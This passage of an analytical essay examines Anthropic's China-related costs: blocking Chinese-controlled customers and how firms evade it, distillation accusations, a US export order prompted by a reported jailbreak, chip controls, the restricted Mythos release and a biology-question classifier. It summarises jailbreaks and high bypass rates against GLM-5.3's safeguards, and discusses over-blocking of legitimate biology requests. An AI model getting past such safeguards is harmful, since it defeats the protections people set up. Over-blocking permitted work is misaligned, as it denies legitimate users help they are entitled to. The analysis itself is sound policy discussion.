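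The early figure may have been too high, because some Chinese customers would have left anyway for cheaper Chinese models, and others found a way around the rule and presumably kept paying. It may also have been too low, because some of the lost business went straight to a competitor. The co-founder of an AI startup in Beijing told The Information that his access to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, suddenly stopped after Anthropic announced identity checks. He couldn't say whether the checks were the reason, but by the weekend he had switched to OpenAI's equivalent, Codex.

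The founder's story supports Amodei's claim that the policy costs Anthropic money, but it weakens the claim about security. OpenAI's terms didn't allow customers in Beijing either, and the founder still had a frontier American model within days. A company that enforces a restriction more strictly than its rivals can lose a sale without doing much to keep the buyer from getting a similar product.

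### How companies get around the rule

Evasion usually involves someone in a permitted place. A reseller there may open accounts and pass on requests from people who couldn't open their own, or a large company may use a foreign branch. In July 2026, *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) described reports that Ant Group, which runs the payment service Alipay, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, had used overseas entities and cloud services this way. According to OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*, people familiar with the matter said Ant had given employees corporate Claude accounts, which they reached through an internal network connected to its Singapore entity.

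This is the nearest thing to evidence that Anthropic has sold to PRC-controlled companies since the rule took effect. Somebody presumably paid for Ant's accounts, so some Chinese money probably reached Anthropic. But the sources described a way around the restrictions rather than a deal with Anthropic, and Anthropic responded by tightening its detection. There is no public evidence that it has knowingly sold to such a company under the new rule.

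When Anthropic announced the rule in September 2025, it acknowledged that companies from China were still using its services through subsidiaries abroad. Amodei's claim that the rule cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars implies that the company had been earning roughly that much from PRC-controlled companies, or expected to soon. A critic could reasonably ask why Anthropic took until 2025 to stop these sales.

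Anthropic says it enforces the policy with detection systems it keeps updating and works with partners to find and ban accounts, The Free Press Journal reported. In April 2026 it added identity checks, which may include asking users for a government ID and a selfie. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026), Anthropic may check users who access Claude from an unsupported region or appear to be reselling it.

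The results look uneven. EconoTimes collected reports from users with Chinese passports. One passed a review but later lost access, another passed on October 31 but failed a second review on November 12, and others kept using Claude without trouble. The rule is based on location and ownership, not citizenship, so a Chinese citizen who lives in Paris and works for a French company should be able to use Claude. A passport is poor evidence of where someone lives and even poorer evidence of who owns their employer. Anthropic may have closed accounts based on other information that the users didn't mention, or it may be turning away people its own rule allows. By November 12 it had published no totals for checks or closures, so outsiders can't tell how many evaders it catches or how often it makes mistakes.

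### The distillation accusations

Distillation is a common technique in AI, as ChinaTechNews' *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026) noted. Companies often use it to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. Anthropic objects to competitors distilling Claude without permission, and its commercial terms forbid all customers, Chinese or not, from using Claude to train a competing model.

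On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. It counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges, of which it attributed some 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic later made a similar accusation in a letter to US senators. The Free Press Journal reported that this accusation concerned operators linked to Qwen, the AI lab of the Chinese company Alibaba, and involved thousands of fake accounts and tens of millions of exchanges.

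The February totals work out to about 700 exchanges per account, which an enthusiastic programmer could easily reach. Such campaigns are hard to catch partly because no single account has to look strange, so Anthropic has to notice that thousands of accounts are behaving alike.

Anthropic can easily count accounts and messages on its own service, but linking them to a particular company is harder, and outsiders mostly have to take its word for those links. The counts also don't show how much the accused companies gained. Depending on the questions, sixteen million exchanges could have taught a model valuable skills it lacked or added little to its other training data.

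China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the claims of industrial-scale distillation and accused the United States of politicizing the issue, according to ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (2026). *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*, an account of Chinese reactions to Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, reported that the February accusations seemed hypocritical and political there. The accusations appeared on the same day that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth summoned Anthropic to the Pentagon and demanded that it drop Claude's safeguards for military use. The charge of hypocrisy is easy to understand, since AI companies, including Anthropic, train their models on huge amounts of text without the writers' consent.

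Other Chinese critics focused on Anthropic's motives. Liu Shaoshan, a director at an AI and robotics institute in Shenzhen, suggested to Chinese media that Amodei wanted restrictions because Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. In a report by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), the technology commentator Xiang Ligang called Amodei's position contradictory because Amodei admits that pacing AI worldwide would need China's cooperation but campaigns to hold China back.

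The point about motive has some force, since Anthropic itself listed competition among its reasons for the rule. But its accusation about fake accounts could be true even if it had a commercial interest in making it. Xiang's objection is more serious for Amodei's wider plan. Amodei could answer that China will have more reason to negotiate if it is further behind, but the policy also reduces trust. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quoted a widely shared post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher. Liu described working on AI as joining a "cruel arms race", wanted the most advanced AI to be open and cheap for everyone, and especially didn't want it in Anthropic's hands. An agreement to slow down would need people like Liu to believe that it wasn't simply a way for Anthropic to stay ahead.

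### What the rule can achieve when Chinese models are open

In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. It performed nearly as well as the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). By October another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, had nearly caught up with Mythos at hacking.

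This greatly weakens the claim that refusing to sell Claude keeps powerful AI from China's military. An intelligence service doesn't need Claude for most purposes, and it would have good reasons to choose an open model even if Claude were freely on sale. It could run the model on its own machines, where no American company could read its requests or close its account.

The rule may still help in the months before Chinese models catch up. If the most dangerous abilities appear first in American models, keeping Chinese companies away from those models delays China's military in getting those abilities. But the delay would be short, perhaps eight months if Mythos is typical.

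A better argument for the rule is based on distillation. If Chinese companies use Claude's outputs to improve their own models and then publish those models, Claude helps everyone who downloads them, including armies and intelligence services. Cutting off the outputs would then slow the development of the models that make the rule look pointless. How much is unknown, because nobody outside the Chinese companies can say how much distillation has helped them. But Anthropic made its distillation accusations in February 2026 and after, when the rule had already been in force for months, and a clause about ownership won't deter people who are willing to open thousands of fake accounts.

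The rule does at least force Chinese AI companies to use fake accounts. Without it, a company could buy access openly through a subsidiary in Singapore, with a corporate contract and much higher usage limits. Now it has to rely on many small accounts that Anthropic can close when it finds them. That makes distillation slower and more expensive, which is a real benefit, but a smaller one than preventing China from getting the AI.

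Amodei defends the policy by its results and treats it as one measure among several. In his September essay, quoted by Global Times, he wrote that a package of measures would slow China enough to widen America's lead "significantly" over the next three to five years. Chhabra had told senators that access to advanced chips was the factor that mattered most. The policy could also be defended on principle, regardless of its effects. Many people would respect a company that refused to supply a foreign military, even if the military could buy the same thing elsewhere.

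Some of those measures would directly affect Chinese models. Axios reported that the Trump administration had considered sanctions against Chinese labs accused of distillation. Dozens of companies, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, signed a letter asking the government not to restrict open-weight models. Anthropic was the most prominent company that didn't sign. Amodei replied in a blog post that Anthropic had never called for a ban on such models, and he described those without dangerous abilities as "a public good". His position is consistent, since he can oppose stolen outputs and dangerous models without opposing openness. But sanctions based on Anthropic's accusations would also weaken some of its cheapest competitors, so the accusations deserve more outside checking than they have had.

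### When Washington cut off Anthropic's foreign users

In June 2026 the US government imposed a much blunter restriction on Anthropic than Anthropic had imposed on itself. On June 9 the company released two new models, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for a limited group of trusted partners. Three days later it announced that it had switched both off for every customer. According to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the government had sent Anthropic an export control directive requiring it to stop foreign nationals from using the models.

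CNA's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reported that the order covered all foreign nationals, even those who worked at Anthropic. It therefore applied equally to a British employee in San Francisco and an official in Beijing. Anthropic's own rule depends on where customers are and who controls them, and most customers had never had to prove their citizenship. Greenberg Traurig warned that AI developers might now need internal controls to establish their users' nationality.

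The Commerce Department issued the order after officials reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards, according to Chow (2026) in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*. Sherwood News' *Anthropic really doesn’t want the US to help China with AI* reported Anthropic's statement that officials had given it only "verbal evidence" of a possible jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said the same technique could affect other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On this account, the problem was what a user could get Fable 5 to do, and the order is not evidence that Anthropic had been selling to Chinese companies.

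The order may well have helped China's AI industry. Lo (2026), in *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI*, argued that cutting off people outside America would only draw their attention to China's open alternatives. Gizmodo's *The AI Cold War Just Got Chillier* noted that, even before the order, those alternatives appealed to American developers tired of the rising cost of tools such as Claude Code. A foreign business that had lost its best model overnight, without doing anything wrong, had good reason to want one that no government could switch off. Anthropic's rule poses a smaller risk of the same kind, since every company it turns away could become a customer of its Chinese rivals.

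Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, nineteen days after the shutdown. Anthropic thought it had done nothing to deserve the order, but its response was conciliatory. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it proposed a common way to score the severity of jailbreaks, which might let a company and the government debate a jailbreak using the same standard before anyone shuts a model down.

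## Opposing chip sales to China

Nvidia and AMD, two American companies that design AI processors, sell the chips that Amodei wants to keep out of China. Anthropic, which doesn't make chips, lobbies Washington to forbid those sales. Blocked shipments reduce Nvidia's or AMD's revenue, whereas Anthropic gives up its own revenue when it refuses to sell Claude to customers in China.

Controls on chip sales could also achieve more than refusing to sell Claude to Chinese companies. A company that can't buy Claude can download a model that is nearly as good, but it can't get processors that way.

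### Why chips are the point of control

Developers train an AI model by running an enormous number of calculations on thousands of specialized chips. They need more chips to run the finished model for customers. This computing power is called "compute". Chhabra told the Senate that chips and the tools for making them are the most important factor a government can control. Talent and data matter too, but researchers change jobs and ideas spread through published papers. Chips are physical objects that very few companies can make, so a government can count them and, at least in principle, stop them at a border.

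China could get around such controls by making its own chips, so Amodei also wants to restrict chipmaking equipment. Chipmakers print the finest circuits onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. *2028*, a policy paper Anthropic published in May 2026, argued that without these machines, and with tighter rules on older deep ultraviolet ones, Chinese manufacturers can't make enough good chips to challenge America's lead. They also struggle to mass-produce high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to a processor fast enough to keep it busy. The paper cited an analysis estimating that the Chinese company Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

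### What Washington has allowed

American policy has changed direction several times. In April 2025 the Trump administration halted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits, and three months later it reversed the decision, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. By January 2026 it was moving to allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, approved licenses for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to records that a House committee released in November and that EconoTimes described in *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The records mark them "Approved, not shipped".

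On July 14 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China's own import controls were partly responsible. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that the first deliveries to ByteDance and the internet company Tencent needed Chinese import licenses as well as American export licenses. Each company could reportedly buy up to 100,000 chips, but had to keep most of them outside mainland China. By then Chinese chips dominated China's market.

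American policy began to tighten in November. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and a leading opponent of tighter controls, resigned as chief executive on November 12. The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026) reported that Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, would replace him temporarily. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns amid investigation* (Revell, Kazin and Betz, 2026) reported that Huang had faced an internal investigation into his relationship with an alleged Chinese spy. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, an analysis of US technology controls published on December 2, identified the woman as an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. Elon Musk and David Sacks, who advise Trump on technology, have cast doubt on the spying allegation.

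Three days after the resignation, BIS (2026) announced a rule on remote access. Until then, a Chinese company that couldn't import a chip could rent time on the same chip in a data center abroad, such as in Malaysia. According to a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters have needed a license since November 19 for advanced chips used in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so the rule covers foreign subsidiaries, much as Anthropic's own sales policy does. Exporters also need a license to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer is American.

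But the government has not withdrawn the H200 licenses, and on December 2 Rhodium Group still treated their withdrawal as a possibility. The administration seems divided. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, while BIS's announcement said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the remote-access rule.

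### Amodei's argument

Amodei has opposed the H200 sales from the start. On January 20, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he called them "crazy" and "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). The following week he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the risks of AI. Quartz quoted its advice on China, "We should absolutely not be selling chips", and its estimate that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away.

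That estimate makes the nuclear comparison more reasonable, but the comparison is still a poor guide to policy. Unlike a warhead, which is a finished weapon, an H200 is a component that a Chinese company might use to train a dangerous model or to recommend videos. The harm from selling H200s depends on how many China gets and what it would have used instead.

*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei, in his September essay on pacing the frontier, urged Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them, and to crack down on smuggling and on China's remote access to data centers abroad. The November rule largely meets the request on remote access, though the Megaspeed scandal may have influenced it more than the essay did.

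His longer writing and Anthropic's policy paper support an argument with three premises:

1. A country's supply of computing power limits how capable its AI can be.
2. Export controls can therefore widen America's lead over China.
3. A wider lead lets democracies negotiate safety agreements from a position of strength.

All three rest on Amodei's view that a Chinese lead in AI would pose a "grave danger" to the United States and the world. Anthropic argued in the paper that authoritarian governments have always needed people to do their watching and punishing, and that powerful AI may remove that limit. It also raised concerns about safety at Chinese AI companies. As of 2025, only 3 of the top 13 had published any safety evaluation results, and a US government test found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with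 8% for American models.

The first premise has good support. For more than a decade, most improvements in AI have come from using more computing power. Better methods also help, but researchers find them by running experiments, which need chips too. As models do more of the research, a country with more chips can run more automated researchers, and its advantage may compound. Executives at top Chinese AI companies have called the shortage of computing power a main constraint and blamed export controls for it. They have little reason to exaggerate, since US officials could take such complaints as proof that the controls work.

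### Whether controls widen the lead

Huang and Nvidia have argued that tighter controls backfire. According to Rhodium Group's summary of Huang's position, cutting China off would speed up its efforts to make its own chips and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American ones. On this view, selling chips preserves influence over China's AI industry.

Anthropic replies that Beijing began its big chip programs years before the controls existed, and that those programs have done little to close the gap. This summer, China restricted imports of the H200 after Washington had approved them. That supports Anthropic's first point, because a government content to rely on American chips would be unlikely to restrict them. Controls probably still help Chinese chipmakers somewhat, because companies that can't buy from Nvidia have to buy from someone else.

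Rhodium Group estimated the effects of two American policies. Under the first, Trump bargains with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent chips through American cloud providers. Under the second, Washington cancels the H200 licenses and strictly enforces its rules on smuggling and remote access. For each policy, the table gives the estimated computing power installed in the United States in 2030 as a multiple of what Chinese companies would have.

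| China's own chip production | Bargaining | Strict controls |
|---|---|---|
| Grows slowly | 5 times | 17 times |
| Grows quickly | 3 times | 5 times |

Strict controls increase the American advantage in both rows. But Huang argues that the controls themselves would make China's production grow quickly. If he is right, and sales would have kept it growing slowly, the advantage in 2030 is fivefold under either policy and the controls make no difference by then. They would still have helped earlier, since Rhodium Group puts the advantage in 2027 at 12 times under strict controls and 7 times under bargaining. Someone who believes, as Amodei does, that the next few years are decisive could reasonably support controls for that earlier benefit alone. Huang has less reason to, since he regards self-improving AI as another step in the technology's normal development.

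Another objection is that Chinese models are only months behind, despite years of controls. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* divides the race into computing power, models and applications, and puts America far ahead in the first. The gap in models is much smaller. In May, Anthropic estimated this gap as "at least several months".

A large lead in chips can amount to a small lead in time because the industry's computing power is growing so fast. If the leading companies quadruple the computing power they use every year, a country with a quarter as much is one year behind, and a country with a sixteenth as much is two years behind. On this crude model, a sevenfold advantage equals a lead of about 17 months. That is more than several months, so Chinese companies must be making up some of the difference in other ways.

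Anthropic attributes China's AI progress to talented researchers, loopholes in the controls, and distillation. It calls the controls "incredibly successful" and thinks that closing the loopholes and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. This may be right, but the explanation would fit almost any result, since it can treat China falling behind as evidence that the controls work and China keeping up as evidence of evasion. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that in July Anthropic urged tighter export controls while saying that Chinese rivals were closing the gap through distillation. This emphasis on distillation is also a difficulty for the policy, because chip controls don't stop a company from copying a model's answers, although they do limit what it can build with them.

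The second premise is probably true for the next few years, because it is hard to see how fewer chips would help Chinese developers in that time. It is far less certain how much the lead would grow, and the third premise holds only if the lead is large.

### Whether a lead would help reach an agreement

A country that is two years ahead can slow down for a year and still be in front. This is probably the best use of a lead for someone who wants to pace AI. It requires an American government willing to use the lead that way, but no agreement with Beijing. BNN Bloomberg's *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026) reports that Trump responded to Amodei's September essay by saying that "whoever wins AI, wins", and then called the effort to make his administration slow AI down a "SICK conspiracy". Chip controls could give his government more time, but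 it may not use any of that time for safety.

Amodei also accepts that pacing AI worldwide will eventually require China's cooperation, which Anthropic believes is most likely when America has a large lead. Beijing's first response was discouraging. Asked about the essay on September 14, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance and that all parties should work together, ABC News reported. The day before, an editorial in the state-run Global Times had dismissed the essay as a "Cold War playbook" for AI.

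A government would probably say such things whether or not it was willing to negotiate. ABC News also reported that Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States sought it from China while restricting China's access to chips.

Amodei answered part of this in early 2025, when an interviewer for ChinaTalk asked how someone who had warned about racing could support export controls. He said the two positions weren't really opposed and that he worried about the United States and China being equally matched. According to Anthropic's paper, when two rivals are closely matched, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. With a comfortable lead, the leading country can be careful.

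This is a good reason to expect more caution from the leader, but it doesn't explain why the trailing country would sign an agreement. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept one that keeps it permanently in second place. Salib would instead use the threat of slowing China's AI to push China toward a deal that slows both countries. Controls used this way help because Washington can offer to lift them. Amodei wants America's lead to grow over several years, but the more Washington insists on keeping that lead, the less it can offer Beijing.

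One can also support the controls and regret the way Amodei talks about them. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz agreed with him about export controls but thought an "aggressively adversarial framing" was unlikely to lead to good outcomes. Comparing China to North Korea does not help keep chips out of China, and it may make Chinese officials less willing to believe that Amodei wants an agreement.

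In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) questioned whether an American lead in AI would be worth as much as Amodei thinks. He agreed that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but asked which capabilities the lead would cover, how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, and how China would react to that prospect. He also questioned the assumption that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances. Amodei can reply that a lead would give the United States time to solve the problem of control. The lead's value would then depend on the United States using that time well and on China not doing something desperate in the meantime.

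The controls have not ended contact between the two governments. According to Rhodium Group, BIS issued its remote-access rule only days before Trump left to meet the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen. The third premise is still the weakest. It rests on a prediction about how Beijing would behave when far behind, and China's push to make its own chips suggests that it would try to catch up before agreeing to anything.

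### Whose interests the policy serves

Critics in both countries say the policy suits Anthropic's business. In Global Times, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University's institute for AI governance made the familiar point about competition from Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, the Shenzhen institute director, said that a company whose product seems to decide the fate of nations becomes "strategic infrastructure", which raises its valuation. Global Times speaks for a government that wants fewer restrictions on China, but the argument's merits don't depend on its source. The American investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Karpf noted that Anthropic was boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion.

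Anthropic has another commercial interest that these critics didn't mention. It buys enormous numbers of chips, and while they are scarce, American companies may be able to buy the processors that Nvidia can't sell in China.

Amodei has mostly responded to the charge that he wants to dominate the industry. In a July 2025 interview, he rejected the idea, attributed to Huang among others, that he thinks only Anthropic can build AI safely and should therefore control it. He called this "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*). Anthropic pointed out that he had argued for a national transparency standard that would also bind Anthropic. Defending his position on open models a year later, he said his objection was to selling chips to China, ChinaTechNews reported.

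Amodei still has a commercial interest in restricting chip sales to China, and could hardly avoid one while running a company that competes with Chinese ones. The best evidence of his sincerity is probably that he supported export controls in early 2025, when Anthropic was much smaller, and kept supporting them when Washington moved to loosen them and OpenAI dropped its support.

In his October post, Amodei listed this support among the decisions that had hurt Anthropic, because it lost the company goodwill with partners it depends on. The most obvious of these is Nvidia, one of its suppliers. In 2025 an Nvidia spokesperson told Fortune that lobbying for "regulatory capture against open source" would make AI less safe, and mocked Anthropic's motto by adding that this was not a "race to the top".

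Despite the quarrel, Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, as part of a partnership in which Anthropic would buy computing power that runs on Nvidia's chips. Anthropic also uses chips designed by Google and Amazon, so it depends on Nvidia less than many of its rivals do. Its new chip-design team may eventually reduce that dependence further.

Amodei's request for limits on remote access may have been riskier for those other relationships. Google, Amazon and Microsoft rent out computing power around the world and would naturally benefit from a policy that let Chinese companies rent American chips under supervision. All three are important partners of Anthropic, so when Amodei asked Washington to crack down on such access, he was opposing a possible source of income for companies whose help he needs.

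Still, there is no public evidence that any supplier has charged Anthropic more, delivered chips late or refused an order because of its views on China. Anthropic has plausibly lost goodwill, and it took a real risk by antagonizing Nvidia while it needed so many chips. But it has apparently not lost a contract as a result, so the risk is weaker evidence of sacrifice than the revenue it gave up by refusing to sell Claude.

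## Delaying powerful models and blocking dangerous uses

Two other decisions on Amodei's list cost Anthropic more directly, because it withheld something customers wanted to buy. It kept its Mythos-class models off general sale from February to June 2026, and it blocks many of the biology questions people ask its best public model.

### Four months with Mythos

Amodei says Anthropic first had a Mythos-class model in February. The company announced the model, Claude Mythos Preview, in early April. In the system card, the technical report that accompanies a new model, Anthropic wrote that it had decided against general release because of the large increase in the model's capabilities. Instead, it gave the model to the partners in Project Glasswing, a program for finding and fixing flaws in important software before attackers exploit them. It also gave access to more than 40 other organizations.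 Anthropic warned that such abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people less committed to using them safely.

An attacker has to find a flaw, such as an input that makes a program crash, and then build an exploit, such as a version of that input that lets the attacker run any code on the machine. Epoch AI, a research group, combined the results of about fifteen benchmarks and found that Mythos Preview was a major advance in building exploits. The benchmarks mostly measure that skill, so they provide much less evidence about whether Mythos was also unusually good at finding flaws. The security expert Bruce Schneier said flatly in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that it was no better than other models at finding them.

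Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on May 22 that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. According to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*, the internet company Cloudflare found about 2,000 bugs in its critical systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found in a comparable scan.

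Schneier complained that the partners had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without details. Anthropic agreed that patching had become the bottleneck. It had a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, because publishing them would help attackers, but this also makes its total hard to check. Mozilla's fixes show that a well-organized partner could make good use of the time, though many others were evidently slower.

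On June 2, Anthropic extended the program to about 150 more organizations, as it announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). A week later it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The export control order would soon interrupt access to both. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has safeguards that stop ordinary users from using it to hack infrastructure or asking it about sensitive biology.

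Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Either Anthropic had made remarkably quick progress or its original warning was exaggerated, and exaggeration is hard for outsiders to rule out. Still, Anthropic released the filtered version in June and has never put the unfiltered one on general sale. The latest successor to the unfiltered version, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, is available only to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists.

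### What happened to the lead

Tests of hacking ability support Amodei's estimate that the delay used up much of Anthropic's lead. At the end of April, the UK's AI Security Institute published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a simulated 32-step corporate cyberattack. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 runs and Mythos Preview in 3 of 10, a difference too small to mean much. No model before Mythos had completed it. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that by late June OpenAI had a specialized version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, that beat Mythos 5 on key benchmarks.

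So Anthropic had a lead in February, but most of it had gone, at least in hacking, by the time the public could buy a Mythos-class model in June. The size of the lead is less clear, because Amodei counts from the month Anthropic first had the model, whereas outsiders know only when OpenAI's models became available for testing. OpenAI presumably had GPT-5.5 for some time before then.

The delay Anthropic chose for safety was probably closer to two or three months than four, because any company tests a new model before selling it and Anthropic would have spent part of February and March doing so anyway. If its researchers could use Mythos during that time, the delay cost the company sales but didn't necessarily slow its work on the next model.

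A more skeptical explanation is that Anthropic didn't have enough computing power to sell Mythos widely. There is some evidence for this. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) reported that subscriptions would include Fable 5 for only two weeks, after which subscribers would have to pay for usage separately. Anthropic planned to restore the model to subscriptions once it had enough capacity. Fable 5 cost less than half as much to use as Mythos Preview, which suggests that the earlier model was also more expensive to run. If Anthropic couldn't supply all its subscribers in June, it could hardly have done so in April. Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's nine decisions were costly but thinks that other legitimate considerations compelled Anthropic to make several of them, sometimes in ways the public couldn't see. He doesn't say which ones.

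But a shortage of computing power explains the small size of the release better than it explains Anthropic's choice of customers. Anthropic could have sold its limited capacity to the highest bidders, but it chose organizations that would look for flaws in important software, and it gave its reason at the time. Most likely, safety determined who got Mythos, and the shortage meant that Anthropic gave up fewer sales than it seems. This supports a weaker version of Amodei's claim, that the delay cost Anthropic some revenue, but perhaps not the full value of four months on the market.

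### What the delay bought

The delay was meant to give defenders a head start, which would end when attackers could get a similar model without safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

The Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, a little over four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai would hold back the weights, the files needed to run the model, for two weeks of safety testing. Z.ai then published them for anyone to download. Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) summarized tests in which Z.ai's model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared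 with 56 for Mythos Preview.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported for Anthropic that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. They took this as confirmation that the head start had been worth having and was now over. Blanco reported that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert was less worried. Lambert pointed out that by October 6 nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. But the weights had been out for only about five weeks by then, and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used.

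Defenders got between four and five months and patched fewer flaws in that time than they found. The delay still had some value, because the owners of important software could search it for flaws while most criminals couldn't. Keeping Mythos restricted also seems to have protected it from distillation. Anthropic described distillation campaigns by seven Chinese labs against its generally available models in its September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, but said it had seen no attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5.

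Other companies seem to have copied the staged release, which would support the idea of a race to the top. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* noted that OpenAI, like Anthropic, requires organizations to register to use its models with the strongest hacking skills. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated it. The delay was short, and Z.ai then released the model to everyone, but it did treat hacking ability as a reason to wait.

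### How a filter screens biology questions

For biology, Anthropic relies more on filtering than on delay. It described the method on August 7 in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Smaller AI systems called classifiers check what users ask Fable 5 and what it produces. When a classifier detects a protected topic, Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology, answers instead.

To build a classifier, Anthropic writes rules about which content is dangerous and which isn't, produces training examples based on those rules, and trains the classifier on them. The classifier can still block a harmless request (a false positive) or miss a dangerous one (a false negative). No set of rules can sort every request correctly, because a question about how a virus spreads may come from a student, a vaccine researcher or someone planning an attack.

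One can think of the classifier as scoring each request by how dangerous it looks. Anthropic has to choose a threshold above which it blocks the request. A lower threshold catches more disguised malicious requests, but also more innocent ones that look similar.

Suppose that people send ten million biology requests and that ten of them are malicious. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
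|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests blocked | 6 | 9 |
| Malicious requests missed | 4 | 1 |
| Share of legitimate requests blocked | 0.1% | 5% |
| Legitimate requests blocked | about 10,000 | about 500,000 |
| Malicious share of everything blocked | about 1 in 1,700 | about 1 in 56,000 |

The strict threshold stops three more malicious requests and blocks about 490,000 more legitimate ones, or roughly 163,000 for each additional malicious request stopped. Nearly all the requests it blocks are legitimate because nearly all requests are. Blocking them would still be justified if one of the three malicious requests would have led to a pandemic. But most malicious requests would come to nothing, and some of the blocked work would have led to treatments. The right threshold depends on how likely the model's help is to make an attack succeed that would otherwise have failed.

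Anthropic initially set the threshold so strictly that Fable 5 launched with almost all biology requests blocked. It expected this to frustrate legitimate users, but the alternative was to delay the whole model for weeks or months longer. After Anthropic retrained the classifier in August, about 85% fewer biology requests were sent to the weaker model in Anthropic's tests.

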